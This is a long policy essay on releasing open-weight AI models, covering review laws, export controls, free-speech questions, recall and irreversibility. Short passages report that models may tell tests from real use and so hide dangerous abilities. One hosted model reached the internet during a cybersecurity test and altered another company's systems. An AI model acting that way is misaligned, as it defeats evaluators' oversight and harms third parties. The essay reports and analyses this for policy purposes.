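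The committees had spent seven months looking at how American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb told them it used Alibaba's models in customer support. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had built its main model on one from Moonshot. DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models. The report did not establish that any of this had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data, but it warned that more capable models might have functions that ordinary security tests miss.

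Garbarino and Moolenaar want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. A ban on government purchases is fairly easy to enforce, because the government is the customer and can demand information from its suppliers. Their report also proposes an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Without one, an agency that bought a tool like Cursor might not know that the tool used a Chinese model.

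These measures could protect the government against hidden faults in the software it uses, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model and using it to attack a hospital. The report also calls for a national effort to develop American open-weight models, because it found none that matched Chinese models on price and performance. Such an effort would make American companies less dependent on China, but the weights would be just as hard to recall after release.

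On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they benefit businesses in many industries, partly by lowering costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The alliance had told NTIA in 2024 that the government should not consider specific policies for open models until it better understood their marginal risk. The alliance's members have an interest in cheap models, but so do their customers. The cost argument is stronger against a general ban than against a two-month review of a few very capable models.

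### Prospects after the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their vote. But bills will lapse if they do not pass before the outgoing Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

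The new Democratic majorities are too small to pass a review law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Trump could also veto a compulsory licence, which his June order expressly disclaimed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House if everyone votes, so a review law without Trump's consent would need substantial Republican support.

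Moran, a Republican, co-wrote the kill switch bill and will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members. The bill is more likely to pass than a licensing law because it leaves companies free to release what they like. Lieu had hoped to pass it in 2026, but by December that looked unlikely. The American AI Security Act also has a sponsor from each party, but it would require more of developers and reached its committees only weeks before the session ended. Gottheimer has said he wants to start with national security and critical infrastructure in the next Congress.

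The Senate draft's prospects are harder to judge because Thune and Cruz will lose the positions from which they led the talks, and the new Democratic chairs may prefer to write their own bill. They might keep the draft's power to block releases. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for a similar power. Democrats may be less willing to accept the draft's override of state AI laws.

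The first bill to advance may be the FRONTIER Act, which would not give the government power to refuse a release. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Lau and colleagues report that its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to expand incident reporting. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The public could learn more about a release from the audits, but the developer would still decide whether to publish the weights.

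Congress was also considering adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill, and the House leaders of both parties supported adding some. These restrictions could pass sooner than any law on model releases, but they would affect only future Chinese models.

### Export controls and published weights

The government already has one licensing system that can cover AI models, the export rules it used against Anthropic. But these rules generally do not apply to published technology and software, meaning anything the public can get and pass on without restriction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced models' weights, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. China's Commerce Ministry plans a similar exemption in its own draft.

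The exemption exists partly on principle, since the United States has long avoided using export law against open science, and partly because a licence can do little about files that foreigners already hold. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on open models if the government applies them "at the right chokepoints".

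The Commerce Department could try to act before a developer publishes a model's weights by sending it a letter like the one Anthropic received. The developer might answer that it was about to make the weights public, and that published technology falls outside the rules. Nobody has tested this argument in court for model weights. If it succeeded, a company could avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights, the one form of release it could never reverse. Congress would probably have to pass a law to be sure of closing that gap.

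After a model's weights are published, the government can still target the companies that people depend on to run it. It can restrict chips and rented computing power, as the Commerce Department did in November, or regulate the cloud companies that run large models for customers. These controls would not cover small models that run on a laptop.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

A law that required approval before publication might also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid something from being published. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after other publications had printed similar information. Courts can allow a prior restraint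 when the danger seems extreme, but it no longer serves its purpose once the information is public.

These protections apply fully only if publishing weights is a form of speech, which American courts have not decided. A developer could argue that weights are information, that researchers study them, and that publishing them shares research results. The government could reply that nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what the developer thinks, and that people download weights mainly to use them, as they would a machine.

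Whether model weights are protected speech can't be decided just by noting that they are numbers, since a film on a disc is also a long series of numbers and is clearly protected. But a film shows what its director chose to show, while a model can produce answers that its developer never imagined. Treating weights as speech merely because they can produce text would be a big step. Yet training them involves many choices about what the model should say, so treating them as a mere machine also seems wrong.

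The closest precedents are about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court sided with him, holding that programmers use source code to exchange ideas and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion without adequate court review. The ruling is influential but not binding, because the court withdrew it so that more of its judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they decided.

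In a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may sometimes regulate code because of what it does. In 2001, a third court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, reasoning that the order targeted the program's function, not any idea it expressed.

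The judges in Bernstein's case stressed that people can read source code, and they did not claim to protect all software. Weights are much harder to read, so they seem closer to the machine-readable programs that the ruling did not address. The later cases suggest that weights get some protection, but that the government can restrict them for what they do if it has an important reason and does not restrict them much more than necessary.

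That position would be easier to apply to some dangers than others. Restricting a model that can break into computers on its own is plainly about its function. But if the worry is that a model explains how to make a pathogen, the government is restricting information because of what people might learn from it. Courts usually judge such restrictions more strictly, although they would take the danger seriously. A review that covered both hacking and weapons, as the one in the American AI Security Act would, might have to meet the stricter standard.

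In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends designing any licensing system with First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible advice for Congress, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system after years of work. These protections would also help shield developers from officials who wanted to punish a company for its politics.

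The Supreme Court set out the main protections in 1965, in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a case about a board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Within a short, fixed period, the board had to either approve a film or go to court and prove that the law did not protect the film. The court then had to decide promptly. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that permit systems unrelated to the content of speech, such as those for large events in parks, do not need all of these protections, but still need clear standards and a way to challenge a refusal in court.

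The Senate draft would let a company challenge a refusal in federal court, which would meet part of the *Freedman* test, but the full test requires the government to start the case itself. The American AI Security Act has a fixed time limit, but judges might consider 60 days long for a prior restraint. If Trump's scheme were compulsory, its classified threshold would make a refusal hard to challenge, because the developer would not be allowed to know what standard its model had failed to meet.

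The government might try to avoid these difficulties by pressuring Hugging Face or another host instead of the developer, but that also carries legal risk. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had used veiled threats to make a distributor stop selling certain books. Hugging Face is free to remove a model on its own, but if officials threatened it into doing so, the developer could argue that the government had imposed a prior restraint through a private company.

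The *Freedman* rules fit films better than they fit open weights. After a missed deadline, the government can still try to stop later showings of a film, but a court order issued a week after a developer publishes a dangerous model would come too late. To prevent this, a reviewer could ask a judge for a temporary ban before the deadline, but it would need access to the weights early enough to have at least some test results to support the request.

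## Who holds which power before and after release

The seven cases involve different countries, laws and motives, but in each, the power to stop a model depended mainly on who held copies of its weights.

| Case | Who could stop publication | Who could stop use afterwards | How completely | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM 2 | Microsoft | Microsoft, platforms and commercial hosts, each on its own servers | The official download ended, but copies were still available two years later | Microsoft deleted the weights within hours |
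| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (hosted) | Anthropic; no court has tested whether the US government could block publication | Anthropic, or the US government by giving it an order | Completely, for every customer | About five hours after the order |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI; outside reviewers could only advise | Platforms and hosts, each on its own servers | Partly, since users keep their copies | No known attempt |
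| Kimi K3 | Moonshot or China's government | Platforms and hosts, each on its own servers | Partly, since users keep their copies | No known attempt |
| Modified GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face | The uploader; Hugging Face could refuse to host it | Hugging Face, on its own site | One version went, but another stayed up | At any time, under the site's terms |
| EU AI Act | The developer; possibly the Commission, through interim measures | The Commission, by a request to the developer | Completely within the EU for a hosted model, partly for published weights | Urgently through interim measures; a provider has at least 21 days to respond before a fine |
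| US bills (none passed) | The government, under the Senate draft | The Department of Homeland Security, for large hosted systems, under the AI Kill Switch Act | Completely for the hosted system, but not for downloaded copies | As soon as practicable after an order |

Microsoft and Anthropic both cut off their models within hours. Anthropic's shutdown reached every customer because only Anthropic and its cloud partners had the weights. After Microsoft deleted its model, people who had already downloaded it still had working copies. Microsoft could have prevented this only by deleting the model before the first download.

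Before publication, one company decides whether to release the model, sometimes under a government that can overrule it. China has tightened its control over this stage since K3's release. ChinaTalk notes that the registration requirement announced in October also covers exports that a company has begun but not finished. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese provider that owned the servers might get a licence automatically. That distinction makes sense if Beijing wants to keep the weights with companies it can give orders to.

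According to *The Great AI Rift*, an NDTV opinion article, the White House's framework for reviewing models before release reportedly covers only the most powerful closed systems. If so, the US government may be concentrating on the wrong models, because closed systems are the ones it could most easily switch off later.

Once a model's weights are published, the developer loses the power to withdraw it completely, and no other company or government gains that power. Platforms, commercial hosts and users each control only their own copies, and a government can put pressure only on those within its territory.

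### Correcting a model and correcting an institution

One argument for relying on AI models is that they are easier to correct than human institutions. Suppose a welfare agency discovers that its officials wrongly reject many claims from disabled people. It would have to rewrite its guidance and retrain thousands of staff, some of whom would keep their old habits. If a hosted model handled the claims, the developer could retrain it, test the new version and replace the old one in every office overnight. If the new version turned out worse, the developer could roll it back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

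This is an advantage of hosted models, but it covers only the technical part of a correction. People in an institution still have to notice the fault, admit it and decide what to do. Fable 5 went offline in an evening and took two and a half weeks to come back, during which Anthropic had to train a new classifier and satisfy the Commerce Department. A developer that profits from a fault may not correct it at all.

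The argument also assumes that someone controls all the copies. Repealing a law can be slow and politically difficult, and it doesn't undo past injustices, but it ends the law's force for everyone, including people who liked it. Old copies of the statute do no harm, because a law has force only while courts and officials apply it. No one can withdraw a published model this way, because anyone who has the weights and a computer can still run it.

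Even very good cooperation would leave some copies uncorrected. If 1,000 organisations hold a model and each independently has a 99% chance of installing a correction, an average of about ten will keep the old version. The chance that all of them install it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 23,000.

If a few people keep running the uncorrected version of a model, how much that matters depends on who the fault harms. If the model flatters its users or gets facts wrong, the people running it have a reason to install the correction, and the few who don't will mostly harm themselves and their customers. If the model helps people break into hospital computer systems, those who keep the uncorrected version will include people who want to use it for that purpose.

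Comparisons with open-source software can hide this difference. The July open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), notes that open-source software now supports most of the internet and is used by the US military. Old versions of such software also stay in circulation, but their users generally want the fixes. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* points out that openness usually makes ordinary software more secure because a community reviews it, whereas users of an open-weight model can easily remove its safeguards.

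Old models fall out of use as better ones appear, which achieves some of what a recall would. But users decide when to switch, and an old model that can help with an attack can still do so after a better one comes out. Correcting every copy of an open-weight model is therefore harder than correcting an institution, although correcting a single copy is easier.

### Permanence as protection

When nobody can recall a model, nobody can take it away from the people who rely on it. A company that hosts a model can promise customers to keep it running, but the company can break that promise, or a government can force it to. Anthropic did not want to cut off its customers on 12 June. A company that publishes the weights doesn't need to make this promise, because it can no longer withdraw the model.

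The June order made this argument much more persuasive outside the United States. *Open or Closed* (2026), from NCUSCR, an American organisation concerned with US-China relations, says the order was the first time a government had treated a leading model itself, and not just the chips it runs on, as a controlled item. *Who controls intelligence?* (2026), an opinion article in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, argues that public services, defence, health care and finance cannot rely solely on access that another country can cut off overnight. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* cites a Politico report that the order had unnerved executives involved in a US programme to sell American AI abroad. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the former US official Saif Khan expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the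 margin.

Many governments already build on other people's weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and developers have disclosed how they built 40 of those. They built 17 from scratch, 19 from an existing open-weight model, and four using both approaches, so 23 of the 40 depended at least partly on weights that somebody else had published. The users include several rich countries. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which had Japanese government funding, was built on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's Sea-Lion was built on Alibaba's Qwen.

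Individuals and researchers have similar reasons to want permanence. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post that also takes the dangers seriously, says an open-weight model is the only kind a user can truly own. Its author worries that people without one could end up as "corporate serfs". Researchers can repeat an experiment on the same version of an open-weight model. According to NDTV, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made a more political case in August, arguing that it is dangerous in itself for a few companies to control AI. Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving weights away costs it little and hurts rivals that sell access.

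This protection covers only the models people already have. In October, Beijing proposed requiring licences to export China's largest models. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described the draft as a sign that China's longtime support for open weights might be changing. A ministry that had downloaded K3 could keep it whatever Beijing decided, but it would have no right to K3's successors.

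That is a serious gap, because models age quickly and most of the current open ones come from China. Transpacifica wrote in July that Chinese developers supplied practically all the up-to-date open language models in the world. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty for Indian businesses that had expected to keep receiving new versions. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is not shutting off the supply for now but is making clear that it can. The Centre for Future Generations similarly warns Europe that uncritical use of Chinese models replaces one dependency with another.

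A country that has the weights permanently also needs chips and engineers, which open release does not provide. According to the IAPP article, open release also moves the cost of computing onto the countries that use the models. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, compares the weights to the cheap equipment that Chinese companies used to enter foreign telephone networks. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power over a network it could no longer do without.

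A government could also restrict its own citizens' use of foreign weights. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what such a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. A ban would make domestic companies more dependent on whichever suppliers remained legal, but a ministry in another country would keep its copy. The permanence of the release protects that ministry well against losing a tool it already uses, but does little to keep it from falling behind.

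### One company's choice

The permanence of a release looks worse to people who never wanted it. A hospital in Manila may have no interest in K3 and still be attacked by someone who uses it. The hospital did not choose that risk, and neither did its government, which had no authority over Moonshot. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), published the day before the weights came out, warns that officials cannot yet measure dangerous abilities reliably. A dangerous model that passes a badly designed test can spread worldwide.

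Many companies impose risks on strangers, and governments usually accept this because they can step in later. A regulator can close a factory that poisons a river, and a newly elected government can set stricter limits. But an open-weight release also binds later governments, because voters who come to think it was a mistake can only change the rules for future models, not withdraw the one already released.

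Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) compare AI developers in *Democratising AI* to BP before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which they attribute largely to cost-cutting. They expect fierce competition to push developers towards similarly rash releases. The comparison is a little unfair to a developer like OpenAI, which delayed gpt-oss to run more tests. But OpenAI's caution did not restrain other developers, and any one of them could carelessly release a dangerous model that nobody can withdraw.

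Withholding a model with a dangerous ability works only if every developer that has such a model withholds it, so the risk of a mistaken release is higher with several developers. Suppose five companies each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real companies use similar tests and would share some mistakes, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it could not fall below the 10% risk from a single company.

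A decision to withhold work can also fail because someone else reproduces it. Seger and colleagues report that Google researchers published a method for imitating the style of images but withheld the code to prevent people from using it to mislead others. Within 11 days, one person had reproduced the method for Stable Diffusion, and then released that version openly. This weakens the case for blaming whoever publishes first, since someone else might have done so soon afterwards. It also means the people affected have even less control than the company's decision suggests.

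All this matters only for models that add serious danger. A small translation model poses almost no risk to people who don't use it. In a statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei accepts this, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and denies that the company ever sought to ban open weights. Keeping a model closed is also one company's choice that affects other people, such as those who might have used the model to defend a hospital.

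Only the choice to keep a model closed can be reversed later, which is a strong reason for caution when the danger is grave and uncertain. That reason is weaker when people need the model now, because releasing it later does not help someone who was locked out during an attack, as Hugging Face nearly was in July. Supporters of irreversible release mostly fear abuse by whoever controls the model, while critics fear abuse by whoever obtains it. Which fear is more reasonable depends on what the model can do and how far people can trust its controller.

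### Access and democratic control

Companies often say that they are "democratising" AI when they publish a model. Seger and colleagues distinguish four things that this can mean:

- more people can use AI;
- more people can help develop it;
- more people share in the profits;
- more people influence decisions about how it is used, developed and shared.

The first three aims spread access or money, which can do good or harm. The fourth is about who decides. A democratic process might choose to spread a technology widely or restrict it, as governments restrict certain medicines and laboratories that hold dangerous materials. Seger and colleagues therefore argue that when the people affected prefer to limit access, their decision takes precedence over the other three aims. They suggest saying "broad accessibility" when a speaker means only that.

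Open release can greatly increase the first two kinds of democratisation while ending the fourth for that model. After 27 July a programmer in Nairobi could download K3, study it and adapt it to Swahili without asking anyone. But no one in Kenya had taken part in the decision to publish the weights. If Kenyans later concluded that the model was too dangerous, their parliament could forbid its use at home, but it could not stop foreigners from using K3 against them. Nor could China's government or Moonshot, because no one controlled all the copies.

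People who defend open release as a way of spreading power tend to overlook who decides to release the model. Emad Mostaque, who led Stability AI when it released Stable Diffusion, objected to a "centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world", but Stability AI was itself unelected. Seger and colleagues observe that Mostaque was defending the decision to publish, not addressing who should make it.

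A model can benefit many people even if few have access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which could also be used to design poisons. Relatively few people, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, would benefit much from using the tool themselves, but everyone could benefit from the medicines. A licensed laboratory could run it on the public's behalf. This works less well for a general-purpose language model, because millions of people have their own uses for it and no laboratory could anticipate them all.

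Keeping the weights private leaves democratic control possible but does not create it. The US government restricted Fable 5 through a private letter from one department, with no public hearing, and most of the people who lost access could not vote in American elections. China's government does not answer to voters in competitive elections. A supporter of open weights can reasonably reply that ordinary people never had a say over these models, so publication took away no power they were using. That is true of most releases so far, though people did lose the chance to gain a say later.

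Giving people a say in a release is difficult when it affects the whole world. Seger and colleagues consider using existing laws and regulators, but their authority stops at national borders. Bodies that bring together companies, academics and campaigners can work across borders, but their members mostly choose themselves. Seger and colleagues are more hopeful about assemblies whose members are chosen by lot to represent the affected population and hear from experts before making recommendations. The aim is a process that people accept as fair even when they dislike the result. Meta had already tried near-global discussions of this kind on other questions.

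*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's forums and an Anthropic project that sought public input into its model's principles as first steps, and proposes levels for measuring how democratic a company's decisions are. An assembly could advise a company on its hosted model year after year and change its advice as evidence came in. But it would have to decide on an open release once, before anyone outside the company had used the weights, and its decision would bind people who had no part in it.

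## Arguments for and against public review of release decisions

The main reason for someone other than the developer to review a decision to publish weights beforehand is that it affects people who had no part in it. Supporters use "public review" to mean at least three things. A government agency could decide whether the developer may publish the weights. Independent evaluators could test the model and publish their findings, leaving the decision to the developer. The people affected by the release could also have a say in the decision.

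### Government review and open review

A government can review a model without telling the public anything. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would examine models before release and would presumably keep much of its evidence secret. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls the Trump administration's existing voluntary scheme "secretive". He also thinks the scheme is voluntary in name only, because the government could impose export controls on a company that does not cooperate.

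The British and American testers who assessed Kimi K3 published their results but had no power to delay its release. METR also had no power to block the release of gpt-oss, and it described its review only after the model was out.

Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of how testers got a model to design a weapon would help other people do the same. But a reviewer can leave out the method and still publish the standard it applied, the main scores and the reasons for its decision. OpenAI did not share its biology thresholds even with METR, though a threshold alone would probably not help an attacker.

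### What waiting is worth

Economists have a standard way of thinking about irreversible choices. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can justify restricting it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with a tract of land that its owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. The owner cannot undo development, and at the start of the second period learns how much each use is worth.

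Let P be the second-period value of preserving the land and D the value of having developed it. The gain from being able to learn before choosing is

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]) ≥ 0,

where E means the average over everything the owner might learn. The first term is what the owner gets on average by learning the values and then picking the better use. The second is what the owner gets by settling now on whichever use looks better on average. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns nothing useful can still make the original choice. Economists call it quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher stresses that it does not depend on a dislike of risk.

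The same reasoning applies to publishing weights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is safe with probability 0.9, and that an immediate open release of a safe model brings a benefit of 10. The model is harmful with probability 0.1, and an open release would then cause a loss of 60. A review takes time, which reduces the benefit of a safe model to 8.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
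|---|---|---|
| Never release | | 0 |
| Publish the weights now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 | 3 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 60 | 1.2 |
| Wait for a perfect review, then publish only if safe | 0.9 × 8 | 7.2 |
| Offer a hosted service that limits the loss to 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 | 8 |

Waiting without learning anything lowers the value by 1.8, from 3 to 1.2. A perfect review then adds 6, the quasi-option value in this example, which brings the value of waiting to 7.2. Publishing now has a positive expected value, so a developer that compared it only with never releasing the model would go ahead, even though waiting for the review would be worth more than twice as much.

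Critics object that real tests are far from perfect. Tests of gpt-oss could set only a lower limit on its danger, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities. But a review can still be worthwhile if it misses many harmful models. In this example, if the review catches a share c of harmful models and passes every safe one, waiting is worth 1.2 + 6c. Immediate release is worth 3, so the review is better if it catches more than 30% of harmful models.

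This threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss. If a harmful model would cause a loss of only 20, the review would have to catch over 90% of harmful models to justify the delay, and at a loss of 10 even a perfect review would not justify it. The calculation therefore supports reviewing models that might do grave harm, but not small translation models.

A review can also err by rejecting safe models. If it catches 60% of harmful models but rejects more than a quarter of the safe ones, it is worse than immediate release. A model that passes this review still has about a 4% chance of being harmful, down from 10% before the review. If companies treated a pass as proof of safety and dropped their other precautions, they could undo some of the review's benefit.

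Delaying a release harms people who would benefit from the model, particularly someone who needs it in an emergency, as Hugging Face did in July. In this example, though, a perfect review is better than immediate release unless the delay removes at least two-thirds of the benefit. The developer can also reduce the harm by offering the model as a hosted service during the review.

Hosting has the highest value in the table because the host can withdraw a harmful model before it does most of its damage. That figure assumes that users benefit as much from a hosted model as from the weights, which is doubtful for a clinic that cannot send out patient records. If hosting delivers less than about 91% of the benefit of the weights, waiting for the perfect review and then publishing is better.

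Fisher notes that waiting is valuable only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. With AI models, some of the information comes from the release itself. The open letter that Microsoft (2026) published argues that open weights let a broad community find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Waiting would achieve nothing if publishing the weights were the only way to discover a model's faults, but a developer can also learn a good deal by hosting the model first or by giving a few outside testers the weights in confidence.

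Developers are often not free to act on what a review finds. The findings on K3 may have helped companies prepare for its release, but Moonshot had already committed to a release date, and nobody used the findings to reconsider that date.

### When someone else would publish anyway

The case for waiting also assumes that waiting prevents the harm. Suppose a rival will publish a model that does the same damage if this one is harmful. A perfect review is then worth 7.2 − 6 = 1.2, while publishing now is still worth 3. If the rival would do so with probability r, waiting is worth 7.2 − 6r and is better than immediate release only when r is below 0.7.

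This is the reasoning behind marginal risk, the standard OpenAI emphasised for gpt-oss. Marginal risk excludes harm that would happen anyway, so in the example it includes only 6(1 − r) of the expected harm.

But the developer, which wants to publish, usually estimates r itself. Suppose five companies each have the same dangerous model. Each could correctly say that its release would add little because the other four were about to publish. All five might then publish a model that none would have released alone. A reviewer could avoid this by considering the five releases together, but it would approve them all if it judged each by how much it added to the others.

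The comparison also depends on how soon a rival will publish. Refusing a release is almost pointless if a rival will publish next week, but if the rival is a year away, software companies have that year to repair their products. Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones help because they suggest how long it takes an ability to reach a model that anyone can download.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index of ability. They scored 8 points lower, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

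The lag is longer for some abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. According to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the UK AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025.

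All of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice what the public tests show. One possible reason is that developers can tune a model for a test they have seen. The post also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers may reach open models through hosting companies that run them badly. If the post's estimate is right, a four-month gap on public tests would really be seven or eight months.

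Refusing a release will therefore usually delay public access to an ability by months rather than prevent it. Those months can help defenders who know what to fix. To give the government early warning, NTIA recommended in 2024 independent or government audits of closed models that surpass the best open ones, because what closed models can do now indicates what open models will be able to do later. An agency that found a dangerous hacking ability in a hosted model in January might have until the summer before people could download something similar. That could be enough time to repair widely used software, but if the danger were biological, it would hardly be enough to develop a vaccine.

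### The unilateralist's curse

Having many developers also makes a harmful release more likely, even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates, with some random error, whether the action would do more good than harm, and acts if the answer seems to be yes. If the action is in fact harmful, one member who is too optimistic is enough to make it happen.

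If each of N developers has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a harmful model safe to publish, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each of five developers has a 20% chance of error, instead of the 10% used in the previous section, the chance that at least one errs rises from 41% to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This can happen even if no developer is greedy or biased towards release. In practice, developers also have commercial reasons to publish, which probably makes optimistic errors more common.

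Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each member of a group should become more cautious as the group grows. A developer should ask what it would conclude if it knew it was the most optimistic member, because its decision changes the outcome only in that case. In their worked example, a member of a pair should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard errors, and a member of a group of four only if it exceeds one standard error. Developers cannot measure the benefit of a release this precisely, but they can still ask why competent rivals have held back.

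A majority vote would help more. If the five developers voted and followed the result, they would make the wrong decision only if at least three of them were wrong, and the chance of that is about 6%. But competitors that agreed not to release a product could violate antitrust law. Lawfare notes that the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade and that cooperation on unreleased models may face more legal uncertainty than work on public ones. A government reviewer could decide for all the developers without such an agreement.

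National review only partly solves the problem, because each government controls only its own developers. Suppose three of the five companies are in a country with a single reviewer, which wrongly approves a harmful model 20% of the time, and the other two are abroad and decide for themselves. If any approval leads to a release, the chance of at least one mistaken release falls from 67% to 49%. If the second country also has a reviewer that is wrong 20% of the time, the chance falls to 36%. Bostrom and colleagues warn that following national laws recreates the curse between countries, since the most optimistic country is the most likely to allow the action. China's government permitted K3's release, which American officials opposed.

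Requiring every country's consent would not help. When any member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides. If five governments each had a veto and each independently rejected 20% of good models by mistake, at least one would block a good model 67% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council's vetoes as an example. A majority vote would keep any one government from deciding alone, but China and the United States are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on their own companies' products.

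*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another post from LessWrong, objects that people who defied the majority have often been right. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear whether more conformity would have improved history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably disapproved.

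These examples are a good argument against a general duty to conform. They are less persuasive for a model that might help someone cause a pandemic. Handwashing could have been abandoned if it had failed. Ellsberg's leak was irreversible, but it revealed what a government had hidden from its citizens and did not give strangers a new way to harm them. The post itself says that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, need particular caution.

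Ellsberg's case also raises the question of who should vote, since many people outside the government might have supported him. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents who can take an action that two of them favour, while almost all of the millions it would affect are opposed. A vote among the three would approve it. They add that such a vote leaves out people who never acquired the means to take the action because they thought it was a bad idea. In AI, it would exclude researchers who refused to build dangerous models and include those who built them. This is a strong argument for consulting people outside the industry, for example through the assemblies chosen by lot that Seger and colleagues favour. An assembly could judge how much risk people should have to accept, though it could hardly assess a test of a model's hacking ability.

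### Mandatory review with a power to refuse

MacCarthy argues for compulsory review of both open and closed models. He regards publishing the weights as a business decision that does not remove a company's duty to reduce the risks of its product. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a testing company's mistake, and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks this is no reason to test it less rigorously. If anything, he thinks it needs more testing, because Meta will not be able to withdraw it.

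MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but wants a ban on those that fail their assessment. Critics usually object that testing is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. This reply is weak because, as Toh and Jain point out, the company that hosts a model can detect such attempts and cut off the customer. It would be better for the reviewer to remove the safeguards before testing the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

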